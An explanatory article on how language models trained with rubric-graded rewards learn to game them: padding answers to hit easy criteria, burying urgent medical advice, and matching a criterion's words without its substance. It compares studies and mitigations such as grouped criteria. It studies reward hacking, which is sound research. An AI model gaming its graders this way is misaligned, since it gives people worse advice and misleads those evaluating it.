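# How language models game rubric-graded rewards in open-ended tasks

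## How a rubric becomes a training reward

Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes an answer, a scoring procedure gives the answer a number, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For questions with no single right answer, the scorer is often a second language model that checks the answer against a rubric, a written list of weighted criteria. This training can fail through rubric gaming, in which the model being trained learns to score higher on the rubric without giving better answers, and sometimes while giving worse ones.

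The model being trained is called the policy. The model that marks its answers is called the judge, though some papers call it a "verifier" or "grader". The judge's marks add up to the score that training pushes up.

### Why open-ended tasks need a judge

A program can compare the final answer to a maths problem with the correct one, or run tests that a piece of code either passes or fails. Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, credits such checkable rewards with much of the recent progress in reasoning models, partly because a fixed rule is harder to exploit than a learned one. No such rule exists for advice on a sore neck or for a short story. Many different answers could be good, and each would have to be correct, complete, relevant and safe.

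The older approach to the problem is to train a reward model. People compare pairs of answers, and the model learns to predict which answer people would prefer. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rubrics as Rewards* that such models overfit surface features like length and formatting and need a great many comparisons. With a rubric, the judge answers a series of narrow yes-or-no questions instead of rating the whole answer at once.

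In each round of training, the policy receives a prompt and writes an answer, normally without seeing the rubric. The judge then receives the prompt, the answer and the numbered criteria. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses the open-weight model Qwen3-32B as judge and asks it only for "true" or "false" on each criterion. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) also asks the judge to explain each mark, and to pass a criterion with several parts only if the answer meets all of them. The reward is then calculated from the marks.

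### The reward formula

Write $w_j$ for the weight of criterion $j$, and let $g_j$ be 1 if the judge marks the criterion as met and 0 if not. In the version that Wang and colleagues use, the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, g_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

The reward is the sum of the weights of the criteria a response meets, divided by the sum of the positive weights. The division puts prompts with long and short rubrics on the same scale. Gunjal and colleagues point out that the automatic check in mathematics is a special case, in which the rubric has one criterion ("the final answer matches") with a weight of 1.

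Take the question "How does the pH of water depend on temperature?", from a public collection of questions and rubrics called RubricHub. Wang and colleagues print three criteria from its rubric, which in substance are these:

- 10 points if the answer explicitly says that pure water's pH varies with temperature, so that it is not always 7.
- 9 points if it mentions that auto-ionization, the splitting of water into hydrogen and hydroxide ions, absorbs heat.
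- 4 points if it notes that a pH value should come with the temperature of the measurement.

If these three criteria were the whole rubric, it would be worth 23 points. A policy might answer, "Pure water has a pH of 7 only at about 25 °C. The pH falls as the water warms, so always report the temperature along with the pH." This meets the first and third criteria but includes nothing about heat. It earns 10 + 4 = 14 points, for a training score of 14/23, or about 0.61. Everything in the answer is true, but it does not explain why the pH changes.

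Adding up weights like this, called additive scoring, lets one criterion make up for another. An answer that explains the absorbed heat and gives the advice about reporting, but never says that the pH changes, earns 13/23, or 0.57, even though it skips the actual question. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* that quite different patterns of marks can earn the same reward. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) nonetheless calls the weighted sum of separate marks the standard formulation. The main alternative is to give the judge all the criteria at once and ask for a single mark from 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues got their best overall results that way, but a sum is easier to inspect because it shows how many points each criterion contributed.

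Penalties need one more rule, because enough of them can push a score below zero. Suppose the pH rubric also took off 5 points for calling hot pure water acidic. (Its pH does drop below 7, but the water stays neutral because the two kinds of ion stay equal in number.) Under the formula above, the 14-point answer with this mistake added would score (14 − 5)/23, or 0.39. Mahmoud and colleagues instead award the 5 points for avoiding the mistake, which raises the total to 28. The same answer then scores 19/28 (0.68) without the mistake and 14/28 (0.50) with it, and every score stays between 0 and 1. Gunjal and colleagues get the same result by wording pitfalls positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation". These criteria carry a weight of 0.9, against 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one and 0.3 for an optional one.

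Under the second convention, a blank response scores 5/28 because it makes no mistakes. For any one rubric, though, the two scales differ only by a constant offset and a scale factor, and the usual training algorithm cancels both. The choice matters more when comparing absolute scores between papers.

### Group-relative policy optimization

Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics, turns rubric scores into updates to the policy. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of answers. The group has 64 answers in *DeepSeekMath*, 16 in the experiments of Gunjal and colleagues, and 8 in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. The algorithm calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average score from the answer's score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. The update makes answers with a positive advantage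 more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and a larger advantage in either direction has a stronger effect. An earlier method, PPO, needed a second large model to estimate the expected score on each prompt, but GRPO uses the group average instead. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), GRPO often runs with far more answers per prompt than PPO because an answer's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the others in its group.

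Suppose four answers to the pH question earn 23, 14, 10 and 9 points. The average is 14, so the earlier 14-point answer, with its reward of 0.61, has an advantage of zero, and training doesn't push its probability up or down. The full-marks answer has an advantage of about +1.6 and the weakest about −0.9. If the same 14-point answer were grouped with answers that earned 10, 10 and 4, it would be the best of the four and its advantage would be about +1.3.

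A criterion that every answer in the group meets adds the same amount to each score and doesn't affect the advantages, so the policy learns only from criteria on which its answers differ. The basic version of GRPO also gives every word of an answer the same advantage. If one sentence earned the 9 points for auto-ionization, the update reinforces the whole answer, including the parts that weren't useful.

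### Where rubric rewards came from

Researchers used rubrics for evaluation before using them as rewards. Wolfe describes a gradual change in which they began using language models as judges after the release of GPT-4 and wrote increasingly detailed instructions for them, until in many setups each prompt had its own checklist. Separately, safety research beginning with Anthropic's Constitutional AI in 2022 had already based rewards on a fixed list of written principles. In July and August 2025, three papers brought per-prompt checklists into training on open-ended tasks.

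Gunjal and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, had OpenAI models write a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific prompts, working from reference answers. They then used the rubrics to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GRPO. Compared with training on a judge's 1-to-10 ratings without a rubric, their best method produced relative gains of up to 31% on a medical benchmark and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. GPT-4o-mini was both the judge in training and the grader on the medical benchmark, so some of the medical gain, though not the GPQA-Diamond gain, could come from answers that suit that grader.

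In a separate test on the medical benchmark, rubrics that a model wrote with access to a reference answer led to a score of 35.9%, about the same as human-written rubrics (34.8%). Rubrics that a model wrote without the reference answer led to a score of only 32.0%.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes a similar method for instruction following. A model writes a list of yes/no requirements for each of 130,000 user instructions and weights each requirement from 0 to 100 by importance. A judge scores each answer out of 100 on every requirement, rather than giving a plain yes or no, and averages 25 such scores to reduce noise. The method then takes pairs of answers, labels the one with the higher weighted average as better, and trains the policy on those preferences instead of using GRPO. It was the only method compared that improved the starting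 model on all five benchmarks.

The third paper, *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025), went furthest into creative and emotional writing. According to Wolfe, the team assembled about 10,000 rubrics written by humans and machines, and found that selecting rubrics carefully helped more than adding more of them, which brought little improvement. The team was also early to go beyond adding up the scores for each criterion. One of their rules lets a failure on a critical criterion cancel the points from all the others, and another gives diminishing returns for doing very well on a single criterion.

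### The datasets that recur

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is the medical benchmark in those experiments. It contains 5,000 health conversations, each with a rubric written by physicians. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a literature survey, reports that 262 physicians across 60 countries were involved. According to *Dissecting HealthBench*, about 85% of the conversations are in English. Of the three collections here, only HealthBench has human-written rubrics, and its criteria include penalties.

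An answer can avoid some penalties by adding a sentence. One HealthBench user asks how to fix their posture after too much time bent over a phone, and the rubric deducts 5 points from answers that do *not* advise seeing a professional if tingling or numbness develops. Criteria that an answer can satisfy by including something are presence criteria, and they can have negative weights like this one, so the sign of the weight is a poor guide to identifying them.

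*ResearchQA* (Yifei, Chang and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to draw 21,400 scholarly questions and 160,000 criteria, or seven to eight per question, from survey articles in 75 research fields. To meet a typical criterion, an answer must explain a particular finding or cite a particular article. All the weights are positive. Thirty-one annotators, nearly all doctoral students, judged that 87% of the criteria they checked named something that deserved at least a sentence in the answer. This is good evidence that the criteria are relevant, but weaker evidence that the rubrics include everything important.

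RubricHub, the source of the pH question, is the largest of these datasets, with about 110,000 questions in science, medicine, writing, instruction following and chat. *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) generates its rubrics in three steps. A model first drafts criteria using a sample answer as a reference. A second step merges the drafts from several models. Finally, a model compares two very good answers and adds harder criteria to distinguish excellent answers from exceptional ones. Medical and writing questions average more than 30 criteria each. Some of the science questions come from ResearchQA and from the data of Gunjal and colleagues, so results on RubricHub and ResearchQA are not fully independent.

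Li and colleagues also trained a 14-billion-parameter model on these rubrics. It scored 69.3 on HealthBench, above the 67.2 reported for GPT-5, a far larger model. The small model may have become that good at answering health questions, but a rubric score alone cannot show this, because a model can also raise its score in other ways.

### Judge error and rubric gap

Rubric gaming is behaviour that raises the training score but doesn't improve the answer for the person who asked, or makes it worse. People can reasonably disagree about which behaviours count. The definition doesn't require intent. GRPO reinforces whatever scores above average, so a trick can spread even if the policy has no representation of the judge or the rubric.

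Mahmoud and colleagues separate two sources of the problem. One is judge error, where the judge credits a criterion that the answer does not meet. Suppose the policy extends its 14-point pH answer with "This has to do with the thermodynamics of auto-ionization." That sentence doesn't state that the process absorbs heat, as the criterion requires. A careless judge recognises the topic and awards the 9 points anyway, which raises the score from 0.61 to 1.00 even though the reader has learned nothing new.

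The other source is a rubric gap, where the judge applies the rubric correctly but the rubric leaves out something that matters. Suppose the extra sentence is "Auto-ionization absorbs heat, so hot water splits into more ions and turns acidic." The first part is right and meets the 9-point criterion. The claim that hot water turns acidic is the mistake from earlier, but none of the three printed criteria penalizes it. The answer again scores 1.00, even though it misleads the reader. *RubricArmor* (2026) warns that when a rubric taken directly from a language model omits an essential criterion, an answer can fail that requirement without losing any reward.

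The two cases need different remedies and different tests. A better judge would return the first answer's score to 0.61, but even a perfect judge would give the second answer full marks. To measure judge error, Mahmoud and colleagues change only the judge and keep the prompts, answers, rubrics and formula fixed. They replace the training judge with a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which is not used in training, and count a criterion as met only when all three agree that it is. The resulting reference score can still be wrong, since each panel member agrees with human experts only about as well as the experts agree with one another. The panel also uses the same rubric, so its score cannot reveal a rubric gap. To find those gaps, the team asks judges to compare answers without seeing any rubric.

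### When the score and the quality part ways

The general pattern is older than rubrics. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how real quality changes as a policy trains against an imperfect score. Human ratings were too expensive to collect at every step, so they used a large reward model in place of human raters and treated its "gold" score as the true quality. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on the gold model's preferences, then optimized policies against the proxies and tracked both scores.

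The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score rose with it at first, reached a peak and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold score fitted the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained policy and the initial one, a measure of how far training has moved the policy's output probabilities. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on things like the size of the proxy. While $d$ is small the first term dominates and quality improves. The peak comes at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and past it every further step costs quality. Larger proxies and more comparison data gave better gold scores, but a decline still followed the peak.

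Gao and colleagues call this overoptimization, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that others have since found the same inverted U in methods that use no separate reward model. The exact formula for the curve comes from learned reward models, and rubric rewards may not follow it. But the same shape has appeared in at least one case, where Mahmoud and colleagues saw HealthBench scores rise and then fall back under a weak judge while that judge's own scores kept rising.

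## Padding answers to cover more criteria

The most direct way for a model to raise its rubric score is padding, which means adding material because some criterion might reward it, whether or not it is useful to the person asking. Rubrics for different medical questions often reward similar things, such as possible causes, warning signs and advice to see a doctor, so training can reinforce a habit of including all of them in every answer.

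Padding looks like thoroughness. A parent who asks about a baby's fever may not think to ask which symptoms require an ambulance, but a good answer includes them. Additions that don't help the parent are padding. They can do harm by earning enough points to offset a serious omission, or by adding so much text that the reader misses the important advice.

### How easy criteria make up for a missed decision

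Suppose a parent writes that their six-week-old baby has a temperature of 38.5 °C. A fever in a baby this young can mean a serious infection, so a doctor needs to examine the baby urgently. An invented rubric for this question might give:

- 10 points for telling the parent to have the baby examined urgently.
- 4 points for naming signs that call for an ambulance.
- 3 points for listing common causes of fever.
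- 3 points for explaining how to take a baby's temperature.
- 3 points for advising frequent feeds.
- 2 points for advising light clothing.

A two-sentence answer tells the parent to go to hospital now, and to call an ambulance if the baby is limp or struggling to breathe. It earns 14 of the 25 points, or 0.56. A second answer fills a page and suggests watching the baby at home overnight, so it fails the first criterion. It meets all the others and earns 15 points, or 0.60. If these two answers made up a group, GRPO would make the dangerous one more likely and the safe one less likely. A third answer meets all six criteria but doesn't mention the hospital until its ninth paragraph. It scores 1.00 because no criterion covers where the instruction appears.

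The same problem shows up in the expected reward. If the policy meets criterion $i$ with probability $p_i$, additive scoring gives

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, p_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Raising $p_i$ therefore increases the expected reward at a fixed rate, $w_i / \sum_i w_i$, however good or bad the rest of the answer is. Suppose the policy makes the right decision about the hospital in half of its answers and includes each of the last four items in a fifth of them. Making a habit of including those four items, so that each appears in 90% of answers, adds 0.7 × 11/25, or 0.31, to the expected reward. Making the right decision in 60% of answers requires better medical judgement and adds only 0.1 × 10/25, or 0.04.

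*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* makes a general version of this argument about what the reward favours. It doesn't prove that models will learn the easier way to score well during training, which experiments would have to test.

### Presence and absence criteria

Rubrics mostly don't take away points for bad additions, which strengthens the incentive to add material. Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to sort 12,956 criteria, from the rubrics for 500 prompts, by what the judge has to check. Presence criteria, which are met by including something in the answer, carried 90.2% of the weight. Nearly half of all the weight was on specific assertions, such as stating that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass during pregnancy. The other presence criteria covered lists of items, mentions of a topic, safety disclaimers, and features of style.

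Only 8.6% of the weight was on what the team calls absence-based criteria, which require an answer to be correct or to avoid something. The remaining 1.1% fitted neither class. The team attributes this to rubric writers being able to list the facts an answer should contain, but not every way it might mislead or go off topic. The physicians who wrote HealthBench's rubrics did somewhat better, putting 76.1% of the weight on presence criteria and 22.5% on absence criteria.

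To see how this imbalance affects training, the team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical prompts, using GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. The judge agreed with the reference panel on about 92% of criteria. By weight, the share of presence criteria the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was on safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. These points are among the easiest to earn, since much the same sentence about consulting a doctor fits almost any medical question. The average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778.

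### Judges reverse their preference without the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues then had the three-model reference panel compare the trained model's answers with the original model's. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% without it.

The rubric-free judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The trained model gained 1.07 points on completeness but lost 0.85 on factual correctness, 1.10 on relevance and 2.91 on conciseness, and its overall rating fell by 1.02. All three judges agreed on the direction of these changes. Strong judges scored the trained model higher whenever they applied the rubric, so judge error can't be the main explanation. This suggests a gap in the rubric itself. Training with a weaker judge roughly doubled the loss in overall quality.

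Factual correctness seems to have fallen because longer answers contained more claims, and therefore more mistakes. The team extracted the factual claims from answers to 200 prompts at eight points in training, and compared only answers to the same prompt, so that hard prompts would not distort the results. Answers that met more presence criteria tended to make more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20), but the proportion of claims that were wrong showed almost no relationship with the number of presence criteria met (−0.01). Meeting absence criteria had no detectable relationship with length.

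The team calls this evidence correlational. They did not retrain the model with a different balance of presence and absence criteria to see whether the padding went away, and they trained each configuration only once.

The rubric-free judges had instructions to rate conciseness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That standard is sensible for medical advice, but it directs attention to the faults that padding produces. Judges with more neutral instructions might have preferred the original model less often.

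The reversal was also weaker on HealthBench, where the trained model's overall rating fell by only 0.24. Among prompts where both kinds of judging produced a majority winner, the trained model beat the original with the rubric but lost to it without the rubric on 33% of HealthBench prompts, compared with 70% of the team's own test prompts. HealthBench's larger share of absence criteria could explain the difference, but its questions differ too.

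### Coverage rises while appropriateness falls

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests the same problem with two sets of criteria. The team trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO and additive scoring on RubricHub's medical prompts, then tested it on HealthBench. "Coverage" is the score on each conversation's ordinary criteria, the number papers usually report. "Appropriateness" is the score on a separate set of criteria that reflect a consensus among physicians and were not used in training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

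Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Appropriateness also fell for the larger Qwen3-8B, from 62.5 to 29.5. When the smaller model's training was repeated, most of the drop came within the first 50 of 300 steps. Two judges from different model families, grading without a rubric, preferred the untrained model's medical answers, one in about two-thirds of the pairs it decided and the other in nearly all of them.

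One HealthBench user writes only, "My baby has a fever." The trained policy's reply runs to 10,890 characters, yet it fails both physician criteria that apply. The first requires suitable urgency without alarm, and a referral that isn't so wordy that it distracts the parent from seeking care. The second requires the reply either to ask for the missing facts or to explain what to do in each likely situation.

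DeepSeek-V4-Pro assigned both scores, so they reflect a model's interpretation of physicians' criteria. On HealthBench's test of judges, it scored 0.62 for agreement with physicians, while the average physician scored 0.65. It did worst on criteria about the complexity of responses, which is a weakness in a study of overlong answers.

### Testing other explanations

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* then varied one part of the training at a time. The table gives the results for its 4-billion-parameter model.

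| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Additive scoring | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Additive, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Additive, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Additive, strong KL penalty | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| Additive, plus a criterion on scope | 34.2 | 33.7 | 10,600 |
| Grouped criteria, same wording | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
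| Grouped and rewritten criteria | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| One mark for the whole rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |

Halving the limit on answer length made answers 42% shorter but barely changed their appropriateness. Shortening padded answers evidently doesn't make up for the lack of judgement in writing them. But the shorter answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so this experiment doesn't show what would happen if they were equally short.

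Tripling the weight of critical criteria and giving no weight to formatting and duplicate criteria didn't help either. The reward was still a sum, so the policy could still earn points by meeting the easy criteria.

Weak KL penalties, which discourage the policy from diverging from the original model, left appropriateness at about 26 to 28. A strong penalty restored most of the lost appropriateness, but mainly by preventing the policy from learning much, and coverage rose by less than two points.

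The team also trained the original model to imitate answers from RubricHub, each the best of six by rubric score. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, so these answers are not harmful as examples. Choosing the best of six also optimizes for the score much less than 300 steps of training against it.

GPT-5.6-luna, a judge from another model family, gave lower scores overall but showed a similar fall, from 33.7 to 14.4. It also ranked eleven models in nearly the same order as DeepSeek-V4-Pro did, so the fall was not a quirk of one evaluating judge. The training judge stayed the same throughout, so its errors may still have contributed to the fall.

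### Grouping criteria that must hold together

What did help, without halting learning, was to stop paying for each criterion separately. One way is to put related criteria into groups and award a group's points only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Let $W_k$ be the total weight of group $k$. If the policy meets each criterion independently of the others, the expected reward becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in k} p_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

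and the gain from raising $p_i$ for a criterion in group $k$ is

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{W_k}{\sum_\ell W_\ell} \prod_{j \in k,\; j \neq i} p_j$$

The rate of pay for one criterion now depends on the probability of meeting the rest of its group.

If the rubric in the fever example put urgent examination and the ambulance signs in one group worth 14 points, and the other four criteria in a second group worth 11, the two-sentence answer would keep its 14 points and its score of 0.56. The page-long answer would fall from 0.60 to 0.44, because naming the ambulance signs would earn no points without the right decision about the hospital.

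The incentives during training change in the same way. Under additive scoring, naming the ambulance signs adds 4/25, or 0.16, to the expected reward whether or not the decision is right. In the group, it adds 14/25 times the probability that the decision is right, which is only 0.06 if the policy is right a tenth of the time. Once the policy names the signs in 90% of answers, making the right decision adds 0.50, up from 0.40 under additive scoring, so the largest gain now comes from meeting whichever criterion a nearly complete group still lacks.

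*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* introduces ProRubric, a method based on this idea. Before training, a language model sorts each rubric's criteria into two to five groups and rewrites each group as a paragraph. It also adds a failure clause, a condition that cancels all of the group's points, such as delaying urgent care. ProRubric includes this clause because grouping affects only what the criteria mention, so an answer that buries the decision still loses no points if no criterion forbids it.

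Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness lost in additive training. ProRubric recovered 10.8. Both methods also achieved higher coverage than additive scoring. But ProRubric's policy remained 17 points below the untrained model on appropriateness, and its answers were more than three times as long as that model's. The two rubric-free judges disagreed about whether its medical answers were better than the untrained model's.

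Part of the reason is that the group scores are still added together. In the team's example, a user has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. ProRubric combines the 32 criteria for that question into four groups, and the group on recognising an emergency is worth 59 of 233 points. An answer that fails to send the user for urgent care but satisfies the other three groups would still score 174/233, or about 0.75.

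The derivation can't fully explain the improvement either. Asking the judge for a single mark on the whole rubric raised appropriateness to 36.7, and giving groups partial credit raised it to 36.3, though neither method requires an answer to meet every criterion in a group. In both methods, as in ProRubric, the judge never awards points for one criterion in isolation.

### Missing criteria or additive scoring?

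Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the reversal to what the rubrics leave out, whereas *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it mainly to adding up the marks. One of the second paper's own experiments supports both views. The researchers added a single criterion to every rubric, requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. With scoring still additive, this recovered 8.2 points of appropriateness, almost as much as grouping did. Adding the criterion to ProRubric brought the score to 43.1, higher than either change alone.

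A rubric gap and additive scoring both seem to contribute to padding. However, the new criterion covers nearly the same thing as the physician criteria, so part of its gain may come from training on something close to the test. Combining ProRubric with a moderate KL penalty did better still, reaching 48.0 on appropriateness and 30.5 on coverage. Additive scoring with the same penalty reached only 27.9 on appropriateness.

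*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses another alternative to the plain sum, setting the whole reward to zero if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. If urgent examination were essential in the fever rubric, the page-long answer would score zero, however many extra items it contained. This works only if the rubric writer has labelled the important decision as essential.

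Yazdani and colleagues instead estimate a single underlying quality for each answer from the whole pattern of marks, accounting for each criterion's difficulty. Their method produced a lower median answer length than additive training in all 12 combinations of dataset and model. Averaged over the datasets, the reduction ranged from 10.6% to 47.9% depending on the model. The share of criteria met stayed about the same or rose slightly, so much of the extra length under additive scoring was not needed even to satisfy the rubric.

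A sum of the marks for each criterion can rank ordinary answers quite well and still encourage padding once a policy trains against it, because training pushes the policy toward answers that the sum overrates. With the criteria and their marks fixed, *From Structure to Validity* (2026) found no consistent benefit from new weights or from combining the marks in a hierarchy, and concluded that the design of the criteria matters more. But it scored existing answers, so its findings may not carry over to training.

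### Why length is a poor test for padding

Longer answers tend to score higher on rubrics, even without further training. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) tested two models on 406 clinical scenarios, asking for concise, default or detailed answers. From concise to detailed, the median answer grew from about 506 to 1,905 characters for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and from 824 to 2,519 for Qwen3.8-Max. Both models' scores rose with length. Asking for detail also changed the content of the answers, so the result doesn't show that judges reward length itself.

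*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) separates the effect of length from that of coverage. Within a single question, longer answers scored higher, with rank correlations of 0.60 to 0.74 for all six judges. But one family of models wrote answers about 2.3 times as long as another's, and their average scores were almost equal, at 0.875 and 0.868. The judges were rewarding the criteria an answer covered, so extra text helped only when it covered more of them.

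Some evaluations now deduct points for length all the same. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), which describes a medical model, uses a correction from a newer version of HealthBench:

$$s_{\text{adjusted}} = s - c\,(\ell - 2000)$$

Here $s$ is the rubric score from 0 to 1, $\ell$ is the answer's length in characters, and $c$ is a constant for the benchmark. On HealthBench Hard, a difficult subset, $c$ is 0.0000784, so a 4,000-character answer loses about 16 points out of 100. The correction can considerably change how models compare. On that subset, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol scored 38.3 and 38.6 before the correction, and 32.0 and 41.2 after it.

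A deduction like this reduces the reward a model gains from padding, but it penalizes a useful paragraph as much as a useless one. It also gives a bonus to any answer under 2,000 characters, even one that is short because it omits something important.

### Where rubric training does not lead to padding

Rubric training can even make answers shorter. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on prompts containing complex instructions, with an average of 7.4 expert-written criteria each. On 81 validation prompts, the average answer shrank by 33%, from 1,097 tokens to 733, while the rubric score rose from 0.756 to 0.795. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

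This is a modest counterexample to the idea that rubric rewards always produce padding. Answer length showed no clear trend across the 50 training batches. But the team chose the best of ten checkpoints using the same 81 prompts on which it reported the gain. When a second judge graded fresh answers, the gain was smaller (0.023) and could have been due to chance.

The kind of task probably explains much of the contrast. When the criteria check instructions in the prompt, an unrequested paragraph is unlikely to earn anything and may break an instruction about style or format. The largest gains in this run were in fact on style, phrasing and format. With a medical rubric of 30 facts, none of which the policy is shown, including everything that might count is far more likely to raise the score.

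Training on medical rubrics can also shorten answers. In *Health-SCORE*, Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) condensed HealthBench's criteria into 29 general principles, some of them penalties, and selected the relevant ones for each prompt. They trained a model on tasks that involve health data, such as writing clinical notes. Its answers averaged 364 tokens, down from 683 before training. Training on the physicians' own detailed rubrics also shortened answers, to 425 tokens, so condensing the criteria can't be the only reason. Short answers may also suit these tasks better. Yang and colleagues caution that a shorter answer can still rely on shortcuts, such as stock phrases or too many disclaimers.

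Results also vary by domain with the same method. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained a separate policy for each of four domains with additive scoring, then had two rubric-free judges compare each policy with the untrained model. The percentages below exclude ties and pairs where a judge's preference changed when the answers switched order. Appropriateness here is based on four general criteria that apply in every domain, including one against repetition and unhelpful material.

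| Domain | DeepSeek-V4-Pro prefers the trained policy | GPT-5.6-luna prefers the trained policy | Change in appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 100.0% | 98.6% | +16.0 |
| Dialogue | 75.7% | 55.1% | −7.1 |
| Science | 98.8% | 9.7% | −11.2 |
| Medicine | 34.3% | 6.4% | −28.9 |

In writing, the trained policy was better on every measure. One plausible reason is that detail often improves a story or essay, whereas a worried parent needs to find one instruction quickly, but the team leaves the question open. In dialogue, both judges preferred the trained policy even though its answers were more repetitive, which suggests that the added content mattered more to them than the repetition.

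The two judges disagreed almost completely on the science questions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained policy in 262 of 300 pairs, although the trained answers it preferred almost never passed the criterion against repetition and unhelpful material. It apparently gave more weight to the extra completeness than to the added length, and GPT-5.6-luna did not. The questions came from ResearchQA, and a researcher asking them may well want a broad survey. ProRubric scored slightly lower than additive training on that benchmark, 61.1 against 62.9, partly because its answers sometimes left out niche methods that the longer answers listed.

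The rubrics also differ between domains. Science rubrics average 7.5 criteria, include penalties, and often require a derivation, which a passing mention can't supply. The other three domains have 27 to 32 criteria per question, all with positive weights. In a test that edited answers before training, merely naming an item raised scores most in medicine, the domain with the largest fall in appropriateness. With only four domains, the team could not separate the effect of the subject from that of the rubric's design.

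## Matching a criterion's words without its substance

A policy can also earn a criterion's points by using the criterion's words without giving the relation, explanation or conclusion the rubric writer wanted. This exploit, word matching, can take as little as one phrase.

Suppose the policy answers the earlier pH question like this: "Pure water's pH varies with temperature and is 7 only at about 25 °C, because of endothermic auto-ionization. Always report the temperature along with the pH." "Endothermic" means heat-absorbing, so the answer mentions that auto-ionization absorbs heat, as the 9-point criterion requires. It meets all three criteria and scores 23/23, or 1.00. But it doesn't explain the effect or even say whether the pH rises or falls as water warms. The earlier answer, which said the pH falls, scored only 0.61.

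A real explanation would add that splitting water into hydrogen and hydroxide ions absorbs heat, so warming the water produces more of both, and more hydrogen ions mean a lower pH.

A judge that gives this answer full marks has applied the criterion correctly, so the fault is a rubric gap. If the criterion required the answer to explain how the absorbed heat changes the pH, the same phrase would not meet it, and a judge that awarded the points would be making an error. Word matching can exploit both rubric gaps and judge errors. Mahmoud and colleagues analysed wrongly credited criteria and found that the judge had checked only the broad topic in 21.1% of cases and had overlooked a missing rationale or qualifier in 16.6%.

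Padding can at least add real content, such as the feeding advice in the page-long fever answer, even if that isn't what the parent most needs. Word matching adds a term that the reader can't use, and it barely lengthens the answer, so deducting points for length does little to stop it.

Matching a criterion's words without its substance resembles expert shorthand, which is legitimate. A chemist can work out the rest of the explanation from "endothermic auto-ionization", and the phrase might be enough in a note to a colleague. But someone who has to ask how pH depends on temperature probably can't work out the rest.

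### From essay scorers to language-model judges

Automated essay scorers had a cruder form of the same weakness. They estimated quality largely from measurable features, such as an essay's length and the rarity of its words. In 2014 Les Perelman, a former director of writing at MIT, and a group of students built the BABEL generator, which turned a few keywords into grammatical nonsense full of rare words. Commercial scoring programs gave its essays high marks. Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) point out in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* that a language model can similarly pass simple checks in IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that software can verify, by writing nonsense that avoids commas and the letter "c".

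A language model judge can take meaning into account, so it should be harder to fool with vocabulary alone. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested whether naming things still raises a response's score.

### The edit test

The team took an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, edited them to imitate what trained policies do, and recorded how the reward changed. The table shows the average change, in points out of 100. The second and third results columns use the two grouped alternatives to additive scoring from the previous section.

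| Edit to the answer | Additive scoring | Grouped criteria, same wording | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a concrete item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Meet a criterion in part | +2.2 | +1.1 | +3.3 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
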